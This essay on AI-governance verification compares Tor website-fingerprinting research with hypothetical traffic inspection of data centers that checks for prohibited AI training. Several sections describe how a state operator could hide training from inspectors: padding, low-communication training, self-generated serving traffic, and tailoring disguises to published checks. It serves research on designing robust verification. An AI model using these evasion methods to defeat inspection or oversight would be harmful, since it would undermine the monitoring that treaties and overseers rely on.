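# How well the website-fingerprinting threat model fits AI treaty inspection

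## Watching web users and inspecting AI data centers

Website fingerprinting is a technique for identifying the web page a person is loading without reading the traffic. Encryption hides the content of the packets but not their size, timing and direction, which are often enough to identify the page. Researchers have studied the technique for more than twenty years, recently mostly on Tor, a volunteer-run network that people use to hide which sites they visit.

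AI treaty inspection is a newer subject and still hypothetical. If several governments agreed to limit the training of large new AI models while existing models went on serving customers, someone would have to check that a data center declared to be serving models was not also training them. Watching the traffic between its machines is an obvious way to check. This seems to resemble fingerprinting, because the watcher is unable or not allowed to read the traffic and has to identify the activity behind it.

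An inspector can borrow a lot from website-fingerprinting research, including classifiers that work and lessons from defenses that failed. But all of that research assumes a watcher who can only observe and a private person with few means of hiding. In a data center, the party with something to hide runs the whole facility, and the inspector may have rights that no eavesdropper has. Conclusions that depend on the original assumptions about what each side can do may therefore not hold for inspections.

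The question has some practical urgency because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). These steps are far from a treaty, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, so negotiators need some means of checking before they can offer much. An agreement that restricts training but allows inference (running a finished model, for example to serve customers) also needs a way to tell the two apart, as *Detecting Hidden ML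 Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes. Inspectors who overrate traffic analysis will certify sites that cheat, while those who underrate it will ask host states for more intrusive access than they need and may end up with no treaty.

### How fingerprinting works

Tor passes a user's traffic through three volunteer machines, or relays, under layers of encryption, so that no single relay knows both who the user is and where the traffic is going. The first relay, called the guard, and the user's internet provider both know the user's address but not the destination. Fingerprinting is an attempt to identify that destination. The terms "attack" and "attacker" are standard in the literature, but "observer" is a more neutral word for whoever is watching.

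*A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) and *SoK*, a review of defenses by Mathews, Holland and colleagues, describe website fingerprinting in much the same three steps. First, the observer picks a list of pages worth detecting, visits each one repeatedly over Tor (20 to 40 times in the experiments of Juarez and colleagues) and records the traffic. The observer knows the correct label for each recording because it made the visits itself. Second, the observer trains a classifier, a program whose settings a computer adjusts until its outputs match the labels. Third, the observer records a real user's traffic and runs the classifier on it.

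What goes into the classifier is surprisingly thin. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, write the record of one page load, or trace, as a list of pairs:

w = [(t₁, d₁), (t₂, d₂), …, (t_N, d_N)]

Here N is the number of packets, tᵢ is the time packet i passed, and dᵢ is its direction, +1 for outgoing and −1 for incoming. The list omits packet size because Tor packs everything into 512-byte cells. It still holds a good deal of information, since a page with forty small images produces a different pattern of requests and replies from a page with one long text. Older classifiers used features that researchers chose by hand, such as the number of packets, the gaps between them and the length of bursts (runs of packets in one direction). Newer ones are neural networks that take the raw sequence as input.

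The standard observer is local and passive. A local observer sees only the traffic between the user's computer and the Tor network. A passive observer, in the model of Juarez and colleagues, can listen but cannot add, drop, modify or decrypt packets. Internet providers, workplace administrators, somebody who has broken into a home router, and whoever runs the guard all fit this description. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) note in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* that a Tor user typically keeps the same guard for months. A hostile guard operator can therefore watch the same person for a long time. An observer may target one known user and copy that user's set-up when collecting examples, or watch everybody whose traffic passes and apply one classifier to them all.

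Researchers test classifiers in two settings. In a closed world, the user visits only pages on a list, and the observer has trained the classifier on all of them. Mathews and colleagues call this setting clearly unrealistic and useful mainly for comparing methods. In an open world, the user may visit any page, so the classifier must also detect when a page is not on the list. The observer trains it on a sample of unlisted pages too, but the unlisted pages in the test are different.

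*The One-Page Setting*, a 2021 paper on how to evaluate defenses, introduced a narrower test in which the observer only has to decide whether a trace comes from one particular page. This is easier than sorting traces among a hundred pages, and the paper argues that a defense should have to withstand the easier task too.

Most of these tests also assume that the observer can tell where one page load ends and the next begins, filter out background traffic, and train under the same conditions as the user's. Juarez and colleagues listed these simplifying assumptions in 2014. Researchers have since dropped them one at a time, with mixed results for the observer.

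### Counting the errors

In a closed world, accuracy (the share of traces that a classifier labels correctly) is a fair measure. In an open world it misleads, and it takes four other quantities to judge a result. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of visits to listed pages that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent visits that it flags. The base rate is how common listed visits are among all visits. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is usually what an observer most wants to know, and it follows from the other three by Bayes' rule:

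precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

where TPR and FPR are the two error rates and b is the base rate.

An example from Juarez and colleagues shows how much b matters. Their classifier detected visits to four popular home pages with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.6%. If a user is equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, about 133 of every million visits go to one of those four pages, and the classifier flags 107 of them. It also flags some 26,000 other visits, so its precision is 0.4%. Real people do not pick pages evenly. In a log of actual browsing, the same four home pages made up about 3.5% of visits, and at that base rate the classifier's precision is about 53%.

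A precision figure therefore means little without its base rate. Shadbeh and colleagues report that their best classifier reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 at a base rate of 9%, against background traffic from real Tor users. Many classifiers also attach a confidence score to each answer, so an observer can lower the false positive rate by acting only on high scores, but will then miss more visits.

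### How users hide

Users protect themselves mainly with padding, which is dummy data sent along with the real traffic, sometimes combined with delays. The observer cannot decrypt any of the traffic, so it cannot tell dummy packets from real ones. *The One-Page Setting* sorts the defenses into three families.

Noise defenses add dummy packets at random, so that two visits to the same page look less alike. Front, for example, concentrates them at the start of the page load. Mimicry defenses make one page's traffic resemble another's, and may use cover traffic (whole exchanges meant only to mislead). Decoy, for instance, loads a second page alongside the real one. Regularization defenses force all traffic into a fixed pattern. Tamaraw, the usual example, sends packets at fixed rates whether or not there is anything to send, and ends a transmission only at set lengths.

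The protection a defense can guarantee depends on its type. Cui and colleagues describe many noise-like defenses as one-to-one mappings, in which each original trace becomes its own altered trace, and a good enough classifier may still learn to match them. Regularization is many-to-one, and if several pages produce the same trace, no classifier can tell them apart.

That guarantee requires much more data and longer loading times. In the tests in *The One-Page Setting*, Tamaraw added 107% to the data and 184% to the loading time, while Front added 67% to the data and no delay. In *Lightening the Load*, Khajavi and Wang (2025) try to reduce this overhead by grouping pages with similar traffic and giving each group its own, lighter pattern.

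A user cannot run these defenses alone. Traffic flows both ways, and Mathews and colleagues explain that a machine on the far side of the observer has to pad the incoming traffic. In Tor, that machine is a cooperating relay. Mathews and colleagues also review defenses that split the traffic over several routes. These need no dummy data, but they fail against an observer who collects the traffic from all the routes and reassembles it.

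### What training and serving look like on the wire

Training a large model means running many copies of it at once. Each copy runs on its own node, a group of chips with fast links between them, and processes its own share of the training text. The node runs the model forward to get predictions, then backward to compute the gradients, which are how much each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) should change to improve the predictions. Before the next step, the nodes must average their gradients to keep the copies identical. This exchange, called gradient synchronization, moves a lot of data because there is one gradient for each parameter.

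Serving has no such step. A node receives a customer's text and returns an answer regardless of what a neighboring node is doing.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) quantify the difference in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a report from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, a node has to send 1.342 terabytes and receive as much again in each training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the node's total traffic is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round to 10¹¹.

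For serving, they assume a node of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second at two bytes per token. That makes 1.44 million bytes a second, or roughly 10⁶. By the rounded figures, training moves about 100,000 times as much data between nodes as serving does. Traffic they measured on a small test cluster showed a gap of similar size.

An earlier estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found a much wider gap. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 AI chips, with fast links inside each pod and a restricted link to everything else. Gradients came to 131 gigabytes a second in each direction and tokens to 85 kilobytes a second, a factor of about 1.5 million. The two estimates are not independent, since Scher supervised the later project. They nearly agree on gradients, which work out at 134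 gigabytes a second each way in the newer estimate, but they differ on serving speed. The older estimate used 5,000 tokens a second from 16 chips, or about 310 per chip, while the newer one allows 10,000 per chip. The gap therefore narrows as serving gets faster, and a threshold that looks generous today may need revising later.

Even the narrower gap, five orders of magnitude, makes it look easy to tell training from serving. A byte counter is enough if the operator isn't trying to hide the difference, whereas telling two news sites apart may take a neural network.

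All these figures are rough, as their authors admit, and they rest on several simplifications:

- Step times vary a lot, and ten seconds is only a reasonable order of magnitude. The figures are also averages. Real gradient traffic comes in short, intense bursts.
- The arithmetic applies to pretraining in which every parameter changes. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, consists largely of inference with a little ordinary training mixed in, and some other methods update only a small fraction of the parameters.
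- It assumes that nodes synchronize at every step. Under low-communication training, groups of machines exchange updates only occasionally.
- It leaves out the loading of the model. At two bytes per parameter, copying DeepSeek-R1 onto a node once moves as many bytes as nearly eleven days of serving. Loading is a one-way transfer, however, whereas gradients flow in both directions.
- It covers text. Images and video are bulkier, and production systems may also move stored intermediate results between machines to save computation.

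What an inspector can see also depends on where they monitor traffic. Nodes exchange gradients over the data center's internal network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, distinguish this network from the links to the outside world, where they place their monitoring device. If a training run fits inside one building, an inspector who watches only the cables leaving that building sees none of its gradient traffic. A website-fingerprinting observer doesn't have this problem, because everything the user loads crosses the user's own connection.

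### Two sets of assumptions

Writers on treaty verification assume a powerful opponent. Scher and Thiergart plan for well-resourced states that control the data centers. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work against states determined to conceal a violation, and consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The operator in these scenarios owns the chips, cables and switches and runs the software at both ends of every internal link. It can therefore add padding from both ends, whereas a Tor user has to rely on a relay for half of the padding. The operator may also control the traffic measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype in which the inspected party's own machines produce the readings, and they call that version trivially spoofable.

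The inspector is stronger too. Baker and colleagues consider options that include network taps (devices on a cable that copy or fingerprint the traffic passing through), sensors for readings such as power draw, interviews with staff and whistleblower programs. Scher and Thiergart add bandwidth caps, enforceable limits on the data that may cross a pod's boundary in a given time, with cameras and physical inspections to confirm that the caps stay in place. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose goes further and alters the traffic itself, rewriting packet headers and timing to erase hidden messages. It also produces a cryptographic hash of the data that passes, a short code that would not match if the operator later changed its account of the data. The inspector can demand a check of the data behind any hash.

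Encryption also plays a different role. Customers' requests reach a data center encrypted, but a gateway typically decrypts them before passing them to the chips, and Cankaya and colleagues note that unencrypted traffic inside data centers is not unusual. Where the operator does encrypt internal links, it could store the keys so that a secure facility can decrypt the recordings later. In either case, the main barrier between the inspector and the content is the agreement itself. States will want the agreement to restrict access, since Scher and Thiergart expect model code and weights to be among the most sensitive information a government holds.

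The fingerprinter can collect labelled examples by visiting any public page at will. An inspector could collect them by running known workloads on similar hardware, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They recorded 930 five-second traces of the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 chip while it ran language models and non-AI programs. Power draw is telemetry, not network traffic, but the way of getting labels is the same. Alternatively, the inspector could get temporary access to the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart see value in this because it provides correctly labelled measurements from the machines under inspection.

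Sources on the consequences of errors are harder to find, so we have to infer them from what each party wants. An eavesdropper who wrongly concludes that somebody visited a forbidden site may lose little, although that person can lose a great deal. An inspector who wrongly reports a violation accuses a state that complied with the treaty. A missed page visit is often one of many, but a missed training run may leave a state with a model the treaty was meant to prevent and put the other members at a disadvantage for having complied.

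| | Website fingerprinting | AI treaty inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who hides | A private user, with help from volunteer relays | The operator, possibly a state or backed by one |
| Who watches | An internet provider, employer, router intruder or Tor guard, usually in secret | An inspector, with the operator's knowledge and under agreed rules |
| Control of endpoints | The user controls the browser, a relay may cooperate, and the website is beyond the user's reach | The operator controls both ends of every internal link |
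| Control of hardware | The user owns a computer, and the observer at most a router or relay | The operator owns the chips, switches and often the meters; the inspector may add taps, sensors and cameras |
| Encryption | The observer never gets past it | It often ends at the gateway; the operator could keep keys for later checks |
| Length of observation | One page load at a time, though a guard may see the same user for months | Several months or longer |
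| Right to intervene | None | Open to negotiation: bandwidth caps, inspections, demands for stored data |
| Source of labelled examples | The observer's own visits to public pages | Test runs on similar chips, or temporary access to the operator's code |
| Cost of a false alarm | Small for the observer, possibly grave for the user | An accusation against a compliant state, and strain on the agreement |
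| Cost of a miss | One visit goes unnoticed, often with more to come | A prohibited model may exist, and those who complied fall behind |

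## The case that padding fails and the inspector benefits

Web users have tried many ways of padding their traffic, and observers have defeated most of them. If padding rarely hides a web page, it may not hide a training run either, or may do so only with enough overhead to make cheating unattractive. This is an inference, because the research on these defenses covered web traffic rather than data centers. But the evidence from the web is strong, and much of it comes from observers who used only very crude measurements.

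### Total traffic survives most padding

Early defenses padded packets to hide their sizes, because packets outside Tor vary in length and the lengths reveal a lot about the site being visited. In one early test, padding every packet to the maximum size cut a classifier's accuracy to about 7%, which suggested that the defense worked. Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) then tested nine such defenses against seven classifiers in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*.

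The experiments used two collections of page loads, one covering 2,000 pages and the other 775, recorded over an encrypted connection to a single proxy. Each trial drew between 2 and 775 sites at random, took 20 recordings of each, and applied the defense to all 20. The classifier was trained on 16 of these and tested on the other 4. Two of the defenses added small random amounts of padding to packets, five filled packets out to larger sizes, and two reshaped a page's packets to match the sizes typical of another page.

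Three of the classifiers came from earlier papers. Dyer and colleagues wrote the other four, none of which looked at the size of individual packets. These were their accuracies on the 775-page collection, against whichever defense worked best:

| What the classifier measured | 2 sites | 128 sites | 775 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loading time | 82% | 9% | 3% |
| Total bytes in each direction | 98% | 41% | 18% |
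| Bytes in each burst | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| All of these together | 99% | 80% | 61% |
| Nothing (random guess) | 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The numbers of bytes sent and received were enough on their own to tell two sites apart 98% of the time and to pick the right site out of 128 in 41% of cases.

Pages differ a lot in how much data they contain, while repeated loads of the same page need nearly the same amount. Padding packets hides their sizes but doesn't change how many there are, so a page that took 400 packets still takes 400 after each is padded to the maximum. The total number of bytes changes, but usually not enough to make the totals for two pages of different sizes overlap. The total-bytes classifier found the right site among 128 in 80% of cases without any defense, and still did so in 63% when every packet was padded to the maximum. To hide the total, a defense has to add dummy data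 until every page sends about as much as the largest page in the set.

Adding more padding did not reliably improve protection. With one of the random defenses, which added 7% more data, the best of the older classifiers still identified the correct site out of 128 with 91% accuracy. Padding every packet to the maximum size added 58% more data, and the same classifier was still 90% accurate.

This is encouraging for an inspector, because total traffic is also where training and serving differ most, and the difference is far larger than it usually is between web pages. An operator who disguised only the size or order of packets would barely change the total.

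### Hiding the total is expensive

Dyer and colleagues also built a defense that does hide the total, mainly to find out whether anything could. BuFLO sends packets of one size at a fixed interval for at least a set time, and fills the gaps with dummy packets. With 1,500-byte packets every 20 milliseconds for at least ten seconds, the best accuracy among 128 sites fell to about 5%, but the defense added 419% to the data. Settings that added less data gave weaker protection. With 1,000-byte packets every 40 milliseconds and no minimum time, the defense added 94% and the best accuracy was 27%. At that setting, the accuracy of the classifier that used only loading time rose to 27%, from about 10% with no defense, because the slow fixed rate stretched the loading times and so exaggerated the differences between them.

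Even BuFLO's high-overhead setting revealed the length of any page that needed more than ten seconds, because transmission continued until the page finished. Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, addressed this with Tamaraw, which also sends at fixed rates but keeps sending dummy packets until the count in each direction reaches a multiple of a fixed number, such as 100. An observer can then see only which multiple each direction ended on, so no classifier can separate pages that share the same multiples.

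This makes it possible to calculate a ceiling on accuracy without waiting for a better classifier. In a test with 800 sites, Cai and colleagues put the ceiling for Tamaraw at 3.4% when it added 199% to the data, and at 0.4% when it added 687%. For BuFLO, also at 199%, the ceiling was 41.5%. They used different sites from Dyer and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that BuFLO's 5% was low in large part because the classifiers of 2012 were limited.

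They also proved a lower limit on what any defense must cost. Suppose the observer measures nothing but total bytes. A defense can then protect sites only by sorting them into groups and padding each site up to the largest in its group. If *n* sites are equally likely and there are *k* groups, the observer guesses correctly with probability *k*/*n*. For a given *k*, the cheapest defense is the grouping that minimizes

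|S₁| × max(S₁) + … + |S_k| × max(S_k)

where |Sᵢ| is the number of sites in group *i* and max(Sᵢ) is the size of the largest one. Take four pages of 1, 2, 5 and 10 megabytes and allow two groups, so that the observer is right half the time. The best grouping puts 1 with 2 and 5 with 10, which raises the total from 18 megabytes to 24, or by a third. For pages of 4, 4, 5 and 5 megabytes, the same protection would cost nothing. Similar sites are cheap to protect and dissimilar ones are expensive.

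Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense*, reached a similar result for exactly two kinds of traffic, which is the inspector's case. They measure cost by how far a defense shifts the traffic's statistics, for example the gaps between packets. If the two kinds are equally common, the smallest cost that hides the difference completely satisfies

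D_max ≥ ½ × W₁(P₀, P₁)

Here P₀ and P₁ are the statistical patterns of the two kinds, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. The paper also shows that each further gain in concealment requires more overhead than the last. The proof covers only defenses that treat each packet by the same rule regardless of what came before, and a sophisticated operator could use a defense that takes earlier packets into account.

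Neither paper discusses data centers, but the bound on total bytes is easy to apply to one. If the operator wants the inspector's guess between training and serving to be no better than a coin toss, both activities must go into one group, and serving has to generate as much traffic as training. On Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, a node serving customers would have to send about 100,000 times as much data as it needs to. This calculation doesn't establish whether an operator has that much spare capacity.

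A more serious weakness is that Cai and colleagues assume in their proof that a defense can add data but cannot compress or truncate the page. That is reasonable for somebody who wants to read the page, but low-communication training does reduce the data sent. The bound therefore does not apply to an operator who reduces training traffic toward the level of serving traffic instead of padding serving traffic up to the level of training.

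### One page against everything else

The low accuracies against BuFLO and Tamaraw come from tests in which the observer had to name the right site out of a hundred or more. An inspector has the simpler task of telling whether a facility is training, and the closest match in the web literature is the one-page setting. *The One-Page Setting* compared the two kinds of test on the same data, which held 100 visits to each of 100 popular sites and one visit to each of 10,000 other pages. It also tested an observer who watches for any of 50 pages without having to identify which one was visited. Each cell below gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate of the best classifier, a set of decision trees that vote.

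| Defense | Extra data | Name the right page out of 100 | Detect one page | Detect any of 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91% / 3% | 99% / 1% | 98% / 2% |
| Front | 67% | 19% / 8% | 93% / 13% | 80% / 17% |
| Decoy | 98% | 31% / 9% | 91% / 10% | 86% / 13% |
| Tamaraw | 107% | 3% / 4% | 91% / 21% | 51% / 31% |

Tamaraw's failure is the most surprising. When the classifier had to choose among 100 pages, it caught 2.9% of visits at a false positive rate of 4.4%. When it had to look for only one page, with a threshold set to keep the same false positive rate, it caught 37%. Without that threshold it caught 91%, but it also flagged about 21% of visits to other pages, far too many for an inspector to act on a single reading.

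The defense itself was unchanged. Tamaraw protects a page only if visits to many other pages end at the same length. Repeated visits to one page have similar lengths, so after padding they end at only a few lengths, while visits to thousands of other pages end at many. As a result, two-thirds of the visits to other pages ended at a length that no visit to the monitored page shared. A rule that assigned each length to the monitored page or to the other pages, whichever had more traces at that length, caught 92.5% of monitored visits with 17.6% false positives and needed no machine learning. For one of the sites, flagging every trace of between 3,500 and 6,000 packets was enough.

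Decoy, which loads a second page alongside the one the user wanted, fails for a different reason, and an operator might be tempted by the same idea. The classifier caught 91% of visits, even though an observer can at best recognize both pages without seeing which one the user wanted. Decoy pages come from a common pool that rarely includes the monitored page. A visit to the monitored page therefore always contains that page's traffic, while other visits hardly ever do, so an observer who detects the page should bet that the user wanted it. The odds would fall to 50-50 only if users loaded the monitored page as a decoy whenever they visited any other page, which they cannot do because the observer decides which page to monitor.

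By the same logic, an operator gains little from running customer traffic on top of a training run, because the gradient traffic is still there. But the operator knows what the inspector is looking for, since the treaty names it. Unlike a web user, it could constantly generate traffic that resembles the target, in this case training, and the inspector would see no change when a real run began. However, a site that claims only to serve customers would have to explain why its nodes exchange terabytes, while web users don't have to explain their traffic.

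Heavier padding does work in the one-page setting. *The One-Page Setting* added more random padding to the end of each Tamaraw trace until the extra data reached 200%, and the classifier dropped to 70% true positives with 38% false positives. Against Front with the same amount of extra data, it had 80% true positives and 25% false positives.

### Newer defenses and newer classifiers

Attacks and defenses have both developed since these experiments, and the lower-overhead defenses have done badly. Mathews and colleagues re-tested nine of them and found many much less secure than their designers had reported, often because the original tests had not let the classifier adapt to the defense. A classifier could still identify 82% of page loads protected by Front in a closed world. Khajavi and Wang's comparison found that by 2025 the strongest published attack had reached 96% against Front. The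 best result against Tamaraw was 25%, and Tamaraw's guarantee still held.

That guarantee still requires much more data and longer loading times. In Khajavi and Wang's tests on a standard collection of 95 sites, Tamaraw increased the amount of data by 158% to 258% on average and the loading time by 83% to 199%, depending on how coarsely it rounded the lengths. Their lighter version cut the two overheads by as much as 99 percentage points combined, but the largest reductions came with the smallest groups of similar traffic, which protect least. With groups of two traffic patterns and fine rounding, the ceiling on the attacker's accuracy was about 75%. Lowering it below 17% required groups of 30 and the coarsest rounding.

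Defeating Front no longer takes much equipment. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only 95,103 parameters on ordinary processors, using only the direction of each packet. It identified 54% of Front-padded page loads among 95 sites, against about 1% for random guessing. On undefended traffic it reached 94%. When they shuffled the packets within each padded trace, which kept the counts but removed the order, and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 8%. In the 2012 experiments, the totals had revealed which page was loaded. Front blurs the totals by adding random amounts of data, but here the order of the packets revealed the pages instead. An inspector should therefore keep more than a byte count, although this was a small closed-world test of a single defense.

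A broader recent evaluation had less one-sided results. In *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several defenses inside HTTP/2, the protocol that carries about 60% of browser traffic. They tried to hide which of 100 pages a user was reading on each of five sites (Amazon, the BBC, Reddit, Udemy and Wikipedia). HTTPOS, a defense that splits up image requests, mostly failed. On Udemy and Wikipedia, the best classifier scored above 0.97 out of 1 even against the defense's strongest setting.

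Other defenses did much better. Cebere and colleagues estimate that user-side defenses left at least 26 plausible pages on four of the five sites, and that well-placed server-side defenses left at least 63 on all five. The true numbers may be smaller, because the methods may not have detected all the leakage.

So padding can work, but padding with a guarantee adds more overhead than most web users would accept, and low-overhead padding without one usually fails. A long list of candidates doesn't necessarily help an operator. Twenty-six plausible pages hide which article somebody read, but an operator whose traffic fitted 26 plausible workloads would still be caught if all 26 were forms of training.

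### From web pages to training runs

The treaty question is yes-or-no, which helps the inspector in two ways. *The One-Page Setting* measured both effects on traffic padded with Front. A classifier trained to recognize 100 pages gave false alarms on 7.5% of innocent visits when a match to any of the 100 counted, and on 0.3% when only a match to one particular page counted. Retraining it to look for that page alone raised detection from 22% to 32% at the same false positive rate.

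But neither training nor serving is as uniform as a single page. Serving covers short chats, long documents, images, batch jobs and future products. If the inspector is looking for training, variety in serving does less harm than variety in training. The innocent side of the one-page test was also varied, with 10,000 assorted pages, and under Tamaraw that variety made the monitored page stand out. When the target was varied instead, with any of 50 pages counting as a hit, detection against Tamaraw fell to 51% with 31% false positives, not much better than guessing. Detection held up better against Front, at 80%, and Decoy, at 86%.

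The range of traffic an inspector must recognize depends on which kinds of training the treaty prohibits. Ordinary pretraining repeats the same large exchange at every step for weeks, so its traffic is about as uniform as traffic gets. Reinforcement learning and low-communication training may look quite different. If the inspector has to catch all three, the task is closer to the 50-page test than to the one-page test.

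Reversing the test, so that the inspector learns what declared serving looks like and flags everything else, would not help. The classifier would then have to recognize the more varied activity, and every new product could set off an alarm.

The classifiers were also trained on padded traffic, which an inspector may not be able to collect. Dyer and colleagues padded the training recordings as well as the test recordings. Xu and colleagues trained on Front's output, and Cebere and colleagues gave each classifier about 400 defended recordings of every page. This is fair for web defenses because the software is usually public, so an observer can install it and record as many padded examples as it likes. An AI operator's padding may be private, and the operator can change it without telling anyone.

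The 2012 experiments suggest how much unfamiliar padding can hurt a classifier. The two random defenses each added at most 255 bytes per packet and increased the data sent by 7%. One drew a new amount for every packet. These amounts averaged out over a page load, so the test recordings resembled the training recordings. The other drew a single amount for the whole load, which shifted the packet sizes in ways that were probably absent from the training recordings. Among 128 sites, switching from the first defense to the second cut the accuracy of an older classifier that relied on packet sizes from 81% to 41%. The total-bytes classifier dropped from 77% to 55%, while the one that combined time, total bytes and bursts dropped only from 94% to 92%.

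An inspector who expects unfamiliar padding should therefore combine several coarse measurements and put less weight on fine detail. The inspector should also ask the operator for labelled recordings of known jobs, made at the facility under its usual padding. These would serve much like the web observer's training data until the operator changed its padding.

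## The case that a data center operator can hide more than a web user

The people who designed web padding were constrained because their users control one computer, share a network with strangers and won't wait long for a page. A data center operator faces few of these restrictions, so the record of failed web defenses may make the inspector's job look easier than it is. Much of this argument is inference from what the two parties are able to do, because nobody has measured them side by side.

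### What the operator controls

A Tor user has to rely on a relay for half of the padding. In *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2016) proposed WTF-PAD, in which the user's software sends the relay padding instructions and can warn the user if the relay sends unscheduled padding. A data center operator runs both ends of every internal link, so it can have all its machines follow one plan and doesn't need such a warning.

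The operator can also shape the traffic before adding any padding. A web user must download a page as its publisher built it, but an operator picks the training method, adapts the software and decides how to connect the machines. These choices affect how much data a job exchanges and how much of it crosses links the inspector can see. Baker and colleagues expect it to be very difficult to tap the links between chips, which are extremely fast and use proprietary designs. An inspector can tap the links between servers more easily but sees less there.

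An operator also has more control over timing than a web user does. Someone who clicks a link wants the page at once, but nobody is waiting for a particular training step, so the operator can pause a run, slow it down or divide it among several sites. The operator can also send requests to its own model. These produce real serving traffic, and an inspector who sees only packets can't tell whether anybody wanted the answers.

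Finally, the operator can study the inspector's rules. A web user doesn't know which classifier the observer is running, but a treaty would state what it forbids, and the parties would probably negotiate the checks as well. Baker and colleagues say that publishing the inspection methods would let outside experts test them and states trust them, but would also let a cheater look for ways around them. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret.

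An operator who knows which test the inspector uses can choose a disguise that works against it, sometimes with little or no loss of computing speed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power draw of a data center. Training makes the power rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between computing and communicating. One way of disguising this rhythm hid 88% of five-minute recordings from tests that looked for a fixed frequency, and it did not slow the chips down. A test that followed the rhythm as it drifted was much harder to fool.

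### Why Tor could not use most defenses

In their 2016 paper, Juarez and colleagues also reviewed whether Tor could adopt the defenses that researchers had proposed by then. One member of the group worked for the Tor Project, which maintains the software. The group objected that most of the defenses were theoretical designs that nobody had specified in enough detail to build, and that the only one then running in Tor, which shuffled the order of the browser's requests, didn't work as expected.

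Defenses that make a group of pages look alike need a database of what each page's traffic looks like. Pages change all the time, so somebody would have to keep updating it. Fixed-rate defenses such as BuFLO and Tamaraw made pages take two to three times as long to load. Tamaraw also has to detect when a page has finished loading, which is hard when the page keeps fetching new content. Every padding scheme depends on the cooperation of a relay operator, who is usually a volunteer.

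Juarez and colleagues designed WTF-PAD around these limits. It never delays real data, and it adds dummy data mainly where an unusually long gap could help identify the page. In their closed-world test, it cut the best attack's accuracy from 91% to 20% while increasing the data sent by less than 60%. But it lacks the kind of guarantee Tamaraw offers, and later classifiers have done well against similar low-overhead defenses. Many of the defeated defenses were therefore weak because their designers had to limit overhead, so their failure is poor evidence of what someone could achieve with heavier padding and full control of the network.

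Several of these obstacles don't apply inside one owner's facility. The operator doesn't need volunteers. It also doesn't have to keep up with millions of pages written by other people, because it knows which jobs it plans to run, can record the traffic of each, and can design the padding to suit them. Tamaraw reveals the rounded length of every page load, but a facility that kept up one traffic pattern for months would hide when each transmission ends, so the inspector would have no lengths to compare.

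The need to avoid delays still somewhat limits what an operator can hide. Slowing a training run leaves expensive chips idle, and a site with real customers loses business if it delays their answers for long.

Bandwidth is less of a problem for the operator than the 100,000-fold gap between training and serving suggests. A site that can train across many nodes must already have links that can carry gradients, so the operator has probably already paid for the capacity. Those links are almost empty while the site is serving.

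### Who pays for the overhead

Padding on Tor delays the user and takes up bandwidth that volunteers supply. Juarez and colleagues thought Tor could handle moderate padding because it had spare bandwidth where users enter the network. They were much less willing to accept delays, which users notice quickly. A defense that doubled everyone's traffic would also burden volunteers and users who didn't need it, so the designers could not simply ask those who wanted more protection to bear more of the burden.

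An operator who cheats bears the whole cost and keeps the whole benefit. Scher and Thiergart plan for states that spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating verification. They warn that a state could train differently from today's companies, which often choose a method simply to save money. They estimate that an operator could make training resemble serving on some measurements at around 20% higher cost, which such a state could easily afford.

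They would therefore like verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude more expensive, for example by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long, though weaker measures could still be useful in combination. Compared with a 100-fold slowdown, most of the overheads that made web defenses impractical look small. A defense that triples the data and doubles the loading time is impractical for a browser, but a state that badly wanted a prohibited model might accept a similar penalty.

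### What verification researchers assume

Researchers who work on AI treaties have mostly reached the same view of the operator's powers without drawing on website-fingerprinting research. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, requires its checks to withstand government hackers who attack the hardware, the software and even the supply chain. It relies on records that the chips keep of their memory contents, which inspectors would compare with the operator's account of its training runs.

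Baker and colleagues assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all be working together against the inspector, on one government's orders. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually plan for. Ordinary security can often rely on one of these parties to check another. For instance, a customer who distrusts a cloud company may still trust the company that made the chips.

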